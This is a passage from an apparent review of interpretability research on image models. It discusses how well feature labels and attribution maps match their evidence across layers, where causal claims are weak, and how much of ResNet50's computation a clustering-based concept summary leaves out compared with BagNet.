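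Han and colleagues also checked the first 100 features of each layer by hand. Before layer 9, the few features whose highest values were in a different place from their evidence all belonged to the class token. The share of features with this mismatch peaked at about 14% in layer 22. The usual way of labelling features therefore points to the right place for most of them, even in late layers, though Han and colleagues acknowledge that these judgements are subjective.

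The labels have weaker support than the maps. Showing that a feature represents "three" would require testing it on similar images with two or four objects. The claim that "Despair" needs both the pills and the frown describes an interaction, so testing it would require removing each separately. The 2025 paper calls its explanations causal, whereas Kim and colleagues say they do not claim formal causal identification.

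Kim and colleagues also summarised ResNet50 by clustering. They took one feature vector per layer from each of 50,000 images, favouring positions that contributed more to the logits, and used the cluster centres as concepts. They then approximated each feature vector by a weighted sum of a few concepts. The part missed by this approximation was between 37% and 69% as long as the vector itself across the eight layers they report. Summarising the network with these concepts therefore omits much of what it computes, whereas grouping the patches of a BagNet leaves no remainder in the mean logit.
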